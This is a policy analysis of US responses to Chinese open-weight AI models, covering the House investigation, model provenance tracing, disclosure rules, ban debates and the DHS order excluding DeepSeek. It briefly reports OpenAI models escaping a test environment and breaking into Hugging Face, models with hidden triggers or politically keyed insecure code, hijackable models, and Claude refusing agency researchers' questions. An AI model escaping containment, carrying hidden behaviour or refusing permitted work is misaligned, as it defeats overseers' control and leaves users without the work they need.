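Unlike download or traffic data, a survey could count the companies that use foreign models. It would have to define use carefully, since a firm where one engineer tried Qwen is very different from one that runs its customer service on it. Its accuracy would also be limited by how well respondents know their own suppliers. The current figures support the claim that Chinese models are popular among American developers who choose open weights, but not any particular estimate of the percentage of American companies that use them.

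### The House investigation

The best evidence about individual companies comes from *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the two House committees published on November 20, 2026. Their chairmen, both Republicans, wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb in April to ask which Chinese models they used, why they had chosen them and what contact they had with the developers. A similar letter went to DoorDash in late July, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Staff reviewed company documents and internal evaluations, and the committees heard from federal agencies, AI developers and academics, partly in classified briefings.

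The committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Before the letters went out, Airbnb's chief executive had publicly praised Qwen as "fast and cheap", and Composer 2's origin was known. The investigation therefore revealed much about how known users work but little about how an official would find unknown ones. Qian complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people worried about Chinese AI often mistake "examples as the whole landscape", and these three cases are easy to misread that way.

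Airbnb runs customized Qwen models for customer support. One is part of an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a republished Reuters story, reports the company's reply that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". Airbnb said it uses only a limited number of Chinese models, all open-source and run only through approved US-based providers that keep its data separate. This can be consistent with the usage figures, because a few models can handle many requests. If the description of the hosting is right, Airbnb has addressed most of the risk of customer data reaching China.

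DoorDash gave the committees the most useful numbers. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and it had authorized and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run. These figures don't show how heavily DoorDash depends on the models, because they establish only that it spent at least $125,000 in total. DoorDash said it could replace most of the models almost immediately, though replacing one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months.

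The company also said that it treats the models' output as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats and checks files for tampering. Uren finds this reassuring, but in Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects companies to ignore security whenever they are tempted by a cheaper product. DoorDash is one counterexample, though a company answering a congressional letter has an incentive to describe its security favorably.

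Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models, had bought Anysphere in August, so there may also have been commercial reasons.

The committees reached five main findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
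2. Cost, customization and strong performance drive adoption. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on distillation, training on the outputs of American models. American data-labeling firms also sell Chinese labs training data, worth about $500 million a year by a Forbes estimate that the committees did not confirm.
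4. Beijing is deliberately using cheap open-weight models to make other countries dependent on China.
5. The risks are growing, and ordinary evaluations may not detect them. For example, independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

The company evidence mostly concerns the first two. The fifth is a weaker case against these three companies. Uren calls the treatment of risk "a bit handwavy", and Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that the committees did not establish that any of the companies' Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak.

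Beyond tracking, the committees' 12 recommendations include a national program to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and government customers. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from buying them. They call for systematic testing of Chinese models, better sharing of threat intelligence, and an independent board to investigate serious AI-related cyber incidents. Other proposals address distillation, sales of training data and coordination with allies. Congress has not enacted any of these recommendations.

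Under the heading "Know What Is Running", the House Homeland Security Committee recommends two measures for finding foreign models. One is a provenance standard, a common way of recording where a model came from, and the other is an AI bill of materials.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program, with their suppliers and versions. Its value became clear in December 2021, when researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a small free component used in thousands of products. Many organizations spent weeks working out which of their systems contained it. An organization with a complete list could have searched it for Log4j.

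An AI bill of materials would do the same for models. Composer 2's entry would name Kimi K2.5 as the base model, and might also list the extra training data and the company hosting the model. If someone later found a hidden trigger in Kimi K2.5, Cursor's customers would know that Composer 2 might have it too.

Ordinary software is easier to identify than AI models. A scanner can often recognize a software component by its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. This also works for exact copies of a model, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so compressing a model or training it further defeats the check. A buyer who uses a model over the internet has no file to scan.

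Someone who has both sets of weights can do much better. Further training usually moves each weight only a little, so a derivative still resembles its parent. One simple measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If further training adds a change one-tenth the size of the original weights, in an unrelated direction, the similarity is

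1 / √(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995.

Even a change as large as the original weights leaves a similarity of 0.71. Two unrelated random lists of a million numbers typically score within about 0.001 of zero. Real weights aren't purely random, so a tester should first score pairs of models with no common ancestor, but the gap is usually too wide to be due to chance.

A vendor can make the parent model harder to identify by reordering the units inside its own model's layers. This leaves the model's behavior unchanged but defeats a simple comparison, so the tester has to match up the units first. Removing layers or merging several models makes the comparison harder still. Because developers of open-weight models have already published the originals, the government only needs to obtain the suspect model's weights to make the comparison.

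Without those weights, testers have to rely on behavior. They can send unusual prompts to both models and compare the wording of the answers, the probabilities the models assign to different words, and how they split text into tokens. Close matches suggest that one model was built from the other, but distillation can also make a model sound like another without using its weights. For the same reason, a model's own statement about who made it is poor evidence. A behavioral match can justify asking a vendor for its weights, but probably shouldn't be enough to penalize the vendor.

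### A rule to make companies disclose

In November 2026 Reuters reported, citing three people, that the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The plan aimed to discourage the use of these models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Representative Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, welcomed it.

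The most important choice is who has to report. The duty should fall on hosts and sellers of AI products, not only on customers like Airbnb, because hosts and sellers are fewer and know more about what they are running. If Anysphere has to tell its customers that Cursor uses Kimi, those customers don't each have to investigate. The rule also needs a threshold, and DoorDash's $5,000 is a reasonable place to start if the concern is dependence. That threshold would be useless for finding attackers, since one of Anthropic's exploit tests with GLM-5.3 Flash cost about $20.

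The rule has to cover derivatives, or companies could avoid it by renaming a model. Officials would have to decide how far back to trace a model's origins. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it says it has "substantially retrained". That version started from Alibaba's weights, so any hidden behavior could have survived the retraining, and the rule should probably cover it. Models that only learned from Qwen's outputs are a harder case, because including them would also cover models whose makers may not know where all their training text came from. Without a definition, Airbnb's phrase "US-origin models" is ambiguous, because it could include Composer 2, which an American company made.

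Public filings about which models companies use let customers choose accordingly and put pressure on companies, but they also let attackers see which models to study before attacking a given company. A confidential filing would be enough for an official who needs to warn users about a flaw, and companies would be more willing to include embarrassing details in it.

The reports of the plan name no statute. OSTP advises the president and has no power to regulate companies, so another agency would have to act. Several existing laws could support part of the plan:

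| Legal power | Whom it could reach | Public or confidential | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities law, through the Securities and Exchange Commission | Companies with publicly traded shares | Public | Misses private companies, and the information has to matter to investors |
| Defense Production Act, through Commerce surveys | Companies relevant to national defense | Confidential by default | A food delivery firm is a stretch, and the power lapses unless Congress renews it |
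| Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act | Most businesses, but not banks | Answers mostly confidential, summaries public | Works through orders to particular companies, so it suits a study better than a general rule |
| IEEPA, the main sanctions statute, and the ICTS rules on foreign adversaries' technology | People involved in covered foreign transactions | Mostly confidential | A free download may not be a covered transaction |

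None of these fits a general duty to post the information on a website. New legislation would be safer, but it could still face a First Amendment challenge. Congress once required companies to investigate whether minerals in their products had funded armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Many reported that they couldn't tell, and in 2015 a federal appeals court struck down the requirement to say on their websites that their products had not been found "conflict free". A statement that a company uses Qwen is more factual than that label and so easier to defend, but openly declaring a campaign to "name and shame", as Reuters describes the idea, would give challengers an argument.

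The greater danger is that the rule would expose careful companies and miss careless or criminal users. Airbnb knows which models it runs, keeps them on American infrastructure and would presumably report them, which would put it on a public list of users of Chinese AI. A competitor that bought the same model under another name from a careless vendor would report nothing, and neither would a criminal with a private copy. Companies would soon learn that they are better off not asking their suppliers too many questions. A falling number of disclosures could then mean either that companies had dropped Chinese models or that they had stopped checking for them.

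A better first step would be to collect confidential reports from the large hosts and from vendors that build AI into other companies' products. Both would have a duty to make reasonable inquiries, and those that corrected honest mistakes would be protected. Federal contractors, who already have to report DeepSeek use, could supply some early data. Officials should then test a random sample of products, including ones whose sellers report no foreign model. If many of those products do contain a foreign model, the government can't rely on the reports to identify which companies to warn.

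## Deciding whether to restrict private use

Once officials know roughly who runs a foreign model, they have to decide whether to act. They could leave private use alone and rely on companies to protect themselves. They could discourage it with warnings, disclosure rules or pointed questions from Congress, while keeping it legal. They could restrict it only where a failure would do the most damage, as the House committees recommend for sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Or they could ban private use, as Senator Josh Hawley proposed in 2025.

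Supporters of restriction mostly cite fairness to American developers and the danger of depending on China. Opponents mostly ask who would obey a restriction and what those people would lose.

### Holding foreign models to American standards

The government took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June, yet anyone can download GLM-5.3. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models need to meet the same standards as American ones. But the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

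The framework that the White House adopted in August did little to change that. Developers of closed models can submit them for government review before release, but they don't have to. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That applies to American open models too, but Chinese developers probably gain the most because they make most of the best ones.

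American developers of closed models still have a legitimate complaint. Besides the Fable order, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forlini (2026) that the company had to work "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) quotes a warning that customers who could lose an American model at short notice "will plan around that uncertainty", partly by adopting Chinese models. Customers with bad intentions can also switch to Chinese models, and then no American company can see what they are doing.

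Suppose the government responded by banning foreign models at home:

| User | Controls on American models only | The same controls plus a US ban on foreign models |
|---|---|---|
| Law-abiding US company | Can switch to a foreign model | Can't switch |
| Criminal in the United States | Can run a downloaded foreign model | Can still run it, but commits another crime |
| Attacker abroad | Can run a downloaded foreign model | No change |
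| Ordinary customer abroad | Can switch to a foreign model | No change |

A ban on private use would mainly affect law-abiding American companies, which are the least likely to carry out attacks. It might briefly inconvenience attackers who rely on an American host, like those behind the malware that Ukraine found in 2025. American developers would gain customers at home but would face the same Chinese competition abroad.

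Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that a ban would miss the people it most needs to stop. In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, he wrote that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". His argument against a ban is more credible because his company would profit from one.

The administration could treat developers equally in other ways. David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House AI czar until March and still advises President Trump, wants lighter rules for American models. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, regardless of its origin or whether its weights are public. He admits that testing would have to be global to work, which would require Beijing's agreement. The US government can't order that, but it could at least test the models that American hosts want to offer.

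Restricting models by tested capability would lead to different decisions than restricting them by nationality. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 started the argument about a ban in July, but a joint evaluation by CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, found its cyber skills well below those of other frontier models, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports. GLM-5.3, which came out a month after Kimi K3's weights, was much closer in capability to the models that had worried the government in June. Although both models are Chinese and open-weight, a capability standard applied equally to all developers would have given officials weak grounds for restricting Kimi K3 and stronger ones for GLM-5.3. The same standard would also cover a French model with the same abilities.

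### Dependence and the Huawei bill

The case for acting early relies heavily on the example of Huawei. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Congress first provided $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, then had to add another $3 billion as approved costs rose to $4.98 billion. Six years later, the work is still unfinished. Seven senators have cited the program in urging the Commerce Department to scrutinize Chinese models.

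These figures are good evidence that removal is expensive, but weaker evidence about how much waiting adds to the cost, because the increase came after Congress had decided to act and may largely reflect a poor first estimate.

Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, thinks Washington has misread the Huawei case. Nobody has publicly confirmed that China used a Huawei backdoor for espionage. In her view, Huawei's power came from being the supplier that customers had to return to. Downloaded weights don't create this power by themselves, but users want the next release, and over time they accumulate customized versions, software tools and engineering skills specific to one family of models. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to bring customers to its cloud business.

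Sharma considers the dependence shallow for now. She says a government ministry that could move to an American model within a few months is not yet locked in. DoorDash is in a similar position, since it expects to be able to replace most of its Chinese models quickly.

So officials can probably wait, as long as they keep checking how hard it would be to switch. They could ask operators of power grids, hospitals and payment systems to try replacing their foreign models once a year and report how long it took. If replacement took longer each year, the case for restriction would get stronger. These tests would cost far less than a ban and would also reveal dependence on a single American supplier.

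### What American users would lose

Defenders also use Chinese models. In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face tried to analyze the break-in with leading American models, but the models' safeguards interfered because the work involved sending them real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own hardware to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

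American developers can give vetted defenders models with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos. That would help, but a company that hasn't been vetted can't wait for approval during an attack. Hugging Face also wanted to keep its sensitive data on its own machines, which rules out most closed models.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of July 24, argues more broadly that open models strengthen defense because many teams can use them to find and fix vulnerabilities. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more. He gives the example of biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while defenders need years to produce and distribute a response. He may well be right, but that is a reason not to publish such models. Once the weights are public, a US ban stops law-abiding defenders from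 using them, while attackers can ignore it.

A restriction could also drive users to less careful hosts. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, predicted that the government would create just enough legal risk to make regulated companies give up Chinese models. He also warned that scaring off the big cloud companies would "drive startups to sketchier providers", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. A startup that left an American host for Moonshot's own service would start sending its data to China, which American hosting had prevented. It is unclear how many startups would switch, but those with little money and no lawyers have the strongest incentive.

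The incentive to use Chinese models is their price. At the widest price gap, 30 to 1, a startup that spends $20,000 a month on a Chinese model would pay $600,000 for an American one. Most would presumably choose a cheaper American model or drop the feature instead. In Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026), one founder said that hundreds of companies would "instantly die", but the founder has an obvious interest in the outcome and gave no figures. Michele Catasta, president of the AI coding company Replit, makes the more modest claim that Chinese models put useful pressure on prices. Researchers would also lose out, because they can examine and modify open models in ways that closed ones don't allow.

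How much harm a restriction would do depends on what American developers offer instead. If a comparable American open-weight model were available at a similar price, users would lose little from a restriction on Chinese ones. It therefore makes sense to build that alternative before restricting the Chinese models.

Other governments' responses also matter. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises Britain not to follow if the United States tightens its restrictions. British companies could then keep using models that their American competitors could not. Semafor reports that Beijing has promised to retaliate if the United States sanctions Chinese AI companies.

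### Choosing among the options

A general ban looks like a bad choice on this evidence. It would make sense if most of the danger came from Americans who would obey it, but there is little sign of that.

The case for restricting private use is stronger in sensitive sectors. Hidden behavior in a model, or the sudden loss of its supplier, would do the most harm in places such as power grids and payment systems. Their operators are easy to identify and already have regulators. Deciding which functions are sensitive is hard. A bank's payment system clearly counts and its marketing chatbot probably doesn't, but a coding tool that writes software for both could be classified either way.

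Officials can discourage private use more quickly than they can restrict it, but discouragement works mainly on companies with compliance departments, which are often already careful. It is more useful when officials can give companies specific information. For example, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models readily followed malicious instructions, so companies could test for that weakness. A general warning about Chinese AI would not have helped them distinguish those models from GLM-5.2, which resisted the known attacks.

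For most other private use, the government can reasonably leave companies alone if they run the models on machines that they or a trustworthy host control. The same applies to other foreign models, though the dependence argument is weaker when the developer is in an allied country.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

In 2025, administration officials considered adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, publishing a security advisory, making American hosts liable for breaches, and using supply-chain rules against Chinese models. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked all of these plans, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) explains that the Entity List restricts what Americans may supply to a company, so a designation would not in itself forbid them to download its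 models. Axios, by contrast, describes a designation as effectively cutting off American access.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. The model was cheap and ranked first on a web programming leaderboard. By then Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had opposed restrictions, had left, and the officials who wanted restrictions tried again.

A senior White House official told WIRED that the debate was "an argument with ten sides." Bessent was perhaps the most aggressive. After Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through covert, large-scale distillation, Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also took a hard line. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who had issued the June order against Anthropic, was less concerned about Kimi K3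 and said his staff had found it weaker than the leading American models. He was also considering ways to encourage American companies to publish open models. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles vetted the proposals and usually made the final decision.

The distillation charge confused the argument, because stealing American technology would be a reason to punish Moonshot but wouldn't make Kimi K3 more dangerous to use. Kratsios himself defended ordinary distillation as a vital part of open innovation, and Ball doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance.

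On July 17, Sacks called the model's success "concerning" and warned that the United States might lose the AI race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But six days later, he wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" because American models were still ahead. Both times, he concluded that the government should regulate AI lightly. He also accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

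He meant OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* recounts a New York Times report that both had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Both accounts can be true, because Amodei openly asks the government to keep advanced chips from China and to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and these measures would hold back Chinese competitors without banning anyone's model. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit commercially from such measures. It was the only leading American developer that declined to sign the July 24 letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

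OpenAI's position was less clear. One of its executives warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. But a spokesperson said that Chinese progress was no argument against openness and called for a national framework. Brockman told reporters that "having more models is a good thing", and the company signed the letter. OpenAI mainly sells closed models but has also published an open one. Forlini suspects that OpenAI feared the government would decide which models companies may offer.

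Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organized the opposition. Their executives worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would win over the White House and lock in their lead, the Times reported. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X and said elsewhere that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models, according to TechCentral.ie. All four companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and Google and Meta publish open models of their own. DoorDash and SpaceX, Cursor's future owner, also signed the letter.

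The letter is more cautious than Huang. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and concedes that altered versions are hard to trace. It never mentions China, so a company could sign it without defending Chinese models in particular.

Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick spent several weeks on the question and discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and even a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After the industry outcry, the administration backed off and concentrated on making American models more competitive. This was an easy compromise, since Bessent had told Wiles that the United States and its allies needed to develop open models faster. Xi Jinping was also due to visit in September, and industry officials expected no harsh measures before then. The retreat is therefore weak evidence that the administration had accepted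 the arguments against a ban.

Better American open models would reduce dependence on China but would not prevent misuse, because they would be just as hard to recall as Chinese ones.

### Bills in Congress and the position since the summer

The release of GLM-5.3 gave supporters of restriction a stronger case than Kimi K3 had. But by mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese AI developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November officials were discussing the disclosure plan because it would avoid new restrictions.

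The government did act to limit the developers' supply of computing power. According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, it said data centers would need a US license to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients, after reports that Huang had an affair with a suspected Chinese spy who had worked for a major Nvidia customer. The requirement is close to what Amodei had asked for in July. It may slow the next Chinese models, but it doesn't affect the ones Americans have already downloaded.

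Hawley's bill would restrict private use the most. The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025 would make it a federal crime for Americans to use AI products developed in China, according to The Debrief's *New Senate Bill*. TechInformed puts the maximum penalties at 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies. Because the ban would depend on where a model comes from, a student who downloaded a harmless Chinese translation model could in principle face prison, while someone using a dangerous model from another country would not be covered.

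Other bills target the developers. A proposal by Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Senator Bill Hagerty's BLADE Act, introduced in August, would also require the government to identify foreign entities behind illegal distillation, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). Neither proposal targets American companies that merely use Chinese models. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing.

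Any of these bills that hasn't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and the Republican chairmen who led the House investigation will lose their committees. Democrats have promised more oversight of AI companies, but their legislative plans are still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In the meantime, lawmakers from both parties want to use the year-end defense bill to tighten controls on chip exports.

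## Excluding foreign models from government systems

The government can remove a foreign model from its own computers far more easily than from anyone else's. In July 2026, while officials were arguing about Kimi K3, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove everything made by DeepSeek. It acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets the government bar a supplier from federal purchasing and systems without congressional approval.

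The act grew out of a 2017 directive in which DHS told agencies to stop using software from the Russian company Kaspersky, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. But it also covers companies from countries that aren't foreign adversaries. The first public order, in September 2025, targeted Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. An official with evidence of a supply-chain risk could also use FASCSA against a French AI developer.

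### How an exclusion order comes about

An interagency body called the Federal Acquisition Security Council prepares the case. A senior official from the Office of Management and Budget chairs it, and the Federal Register lists its other members as the General Services Administration (GSA), DHS, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Justice, Defense and Commerce departments. The procedure has five steps:

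1. The council assesses a supplier or product and consults the intelligence agencies about threats.
2. If it decides to act, it sends a recommendation to the officials who can issue orders and notifies the supplier. It doesn't publish the recommendation.
3. The supplier has 30 days to respond, unless the council grants an extension. It can argue that the council should withdraw or change the recommendation.
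4. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defense systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. Each can adopt the recommendation, modify it or decline it.
5. The supplier can challenge an order in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of being notified.

The public may learn very little from this process. The Acronis order, which applied only to intelligence agencies, gave no reasons beyond a reference to the notice Acronis had received. Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* reproduces the entry on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, which shows that the order took effect on July 11, 2025, two months before it appeared there. An order for one group of agencies can also make a product harder for all agencies to buy. Within three days of the SAM.gov posting,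 GSA had removed Acronis products from GSA Advantage, an online store that serves the whole government.

FASCSA also lets an agency head exclude a supplier from that agency's own contracts. The Pentagon used this power against Anthropic in March 2026, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision on September 25 (Steptoe, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*). The Pentagon had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and argued that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. The court asked only whether this concern was reasonable, and held that the government didn't need to show hostile intent. One judge dissented on intent, and 17 former officials have since urged the court to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon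 fight*). If the ruling stands, a Chinese developer will probably find it hard to overturn an exclusion based on a plausible risk to government data.

### The DeepSeek order

DHS published the DeepSeek order in the Federal Register on October 20, 2026, but it had taken effect much earlier. Reports disagree about the date. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* says Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered the exclusion on June 26. However, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the signed order in the notice's appendix gives July 24 as its "original release date", and MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* says Mullin signed it that day. July 24 is the date to use because the order's deadlines run from the day DHS issued it, even if Mullin signed it earlier.

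Most of the stated reasons concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has wide powers to access companies' systems. DeepSeek collects personal information when users open accounts, and it may also track their devices. DHS warned that questions from federal employees or vendors could reach China and yield "actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programs. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), DHS added that the models might contain malware or other security flaws. MeriTalk also mentions inaccurate, biased or harmful output.

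These are good reasons to ban DeepSeek's app but weaker reasons to ban its weights, which an agency can run on its own servers. The research DHS cited on security flaws, which TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* attributes to the security firm NowSecure, examined DeepSeek's iPhone app. A flaw in the app doesn't show a flaw in the weights. CAISI's 2025 hijacking tests, which used the weights, would have been better evidence.

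None of the order's stated grounds is that DeepSeek's models are too good at hacking. This is reasonable for a purchasing rule, since a model's ability to write exploits doesn't make it dangerous for an agency to use. But it makes the order a poor precedent for restricting a model because of its capabilities.

DeepSeek is also the only Chinese AI developer named in the order, although the data argument applies equally to others that run their own services. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) notes that in September three US security agencies linked six Chinese companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba, to industrial-scale distillation of American models. The order does not stop agencies from running Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is far better at building exploits than any DeepSeek model tested so far. To exclude Z.ai in the same way, DHS would need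 a new recommendation from the council, and Z.ai would get 30 days to respond. The House committees' proposal to bar all Chinese models from federal systems would avoid this company-by-company process.

The order gives agencies two duties that differ in scope. Agencies have to exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement, including from approved-product lists and online marketplaces. They also have to remove those products from their systems, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Read literally, the order lets an agency buy another company's tool built on DeepSeek but requires the agency to remove it immediately. DHS presumably didn't intend that, and using the same definition for both duties would easily fix it.

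Agencies could ask for a full exemption, relief from particular provisions or more time. A request had to identify the product, propose other ways to reduce the risk and justify the exception, for instance by explaining that removal would disrupt a mission-critical function. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides on the requests. They were due within 60 days of July 24, or by September 22, four weeks before the public notice. Agencies presumably received the order directly in the summer. But an agency that learned from a vendor in November that one of its tools contained DeepSeek had apparently missed the deadline. A better order would start the 60 days when the agency discovers the product.

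DHS encourages agencies to monitor network traffic, improve logging and flag unusual activity until they finish removing DeepSeek. The secretary has to review the order within a year and annually after that.

### What counts as "developed using DeepSeek implementations"

How much agencies have to remove depends largely on this phrase. An implementation could mean a running copy of a model, the software around it, or almost any use of it. Some products are easy to classify, and others aren't:

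| Product in an agency's system | Does the phrase cover it? | Does agency data reach DeepSeek? |
|---|---|---|
| Help-desk tool that sends questions to DeepSeek's API | Yes | Yes |
| Search tool that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American host | Yes | No |
| Derivative of DeepSeek's weights under another name | Almost certainly | No, if an American host runs it |
| Another company's model trained partly on DeepSeek's answers | Unclear | No, if an American host runs it |
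| Payroll program whose programmer had DeepSeek write some of the code | Perhaps, on a literal reading | No, unless the programmer pasted some in |

The help-desk tool is what DHS was worried about. It may not carry DeepSeek's name, so a ban covering only DeepSeek's own products could have missed it.

It is harder to justify removing derivatives on the grounds that DHS gave. In 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship. If an agency ran R1 1776 on its own servers, DHS's concerns about data wouldn't apply. The model might still have inherited R1's vulnerability to hijacking. That is a sensible reason to cover derivatives, but it concerns the model's weights rather than where DeepSeek stores data.

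Models trained on DeepSeek's answers raise a different problem, because they may contain none of its weights. DeepSeek made several small models this way in 2025 by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's output. The order covers those as DeepSeek products. If an American company did the same with Llama, its model would probably behave much like DeepSeek's, but the phrase might not cover it.

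A broad reading of the order works poorly for computer code. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, paraphrases the order as covering products "created using DeepSeek". A payroll program would fit that description if one of its programmers had briefly used DeepSeek's chatbot to help write it in 2025, even though the finished program contains no AI model and never contacts DeepSeek. The code might be insecure, but reviewers can check for that without knowing who or what wrote it. Vendors also couldn't honestly promise that their products were free of DeepSeek's help, because there is no reliable way to tell from code which assistant produced it.

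DHS could resolve most of this ambiguity with a short clarification. The phrase should cover products that call DeepSeek's service or contain its weights or a derivative of them. It should not cover ordinary code written with DeepSeek's help, unless the programmer gave the service government data. For models trained on DeepSeek's output, testing for the weaknesses that worry DHS would be more useful than a rule based on how they were trained.

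### What contractors have to do

Under the council's regulation in the eCFR, private companies have to remove or exclude a product only where a FASCSA order applies to them as federal contractors or subcontractors. A procurement rule from October 2023 put this duty into contracts. The clause is 52.204-30 or 52.240-91 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, depending on the contract.

According to Wiley, a civilian contractor with either clause must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them to perform a contract. The inquiry covers products built with DeepSeek and anything from a subcontractor. If the contractor finds such a product, it has three business days to report it. The original clause also requires a second report, within ten business days of the first, on what the contractor has done about the problem and how it will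 prevent another.

The three-day deadline is demanding, but the 2023 rule defines the inquiry as a search for information the company already has, and explicitly doesn't require an audit. A hidden DeepSeek derivative could go undetected, just as Composer 2's origin in Kimi would have. The deadline also starts only when the contractor identifies the product, so this rule too favors companies that ask their suppliers few questions. DHS could improve the rule by requiring an AI bill of materials for every AI product sold to the government.

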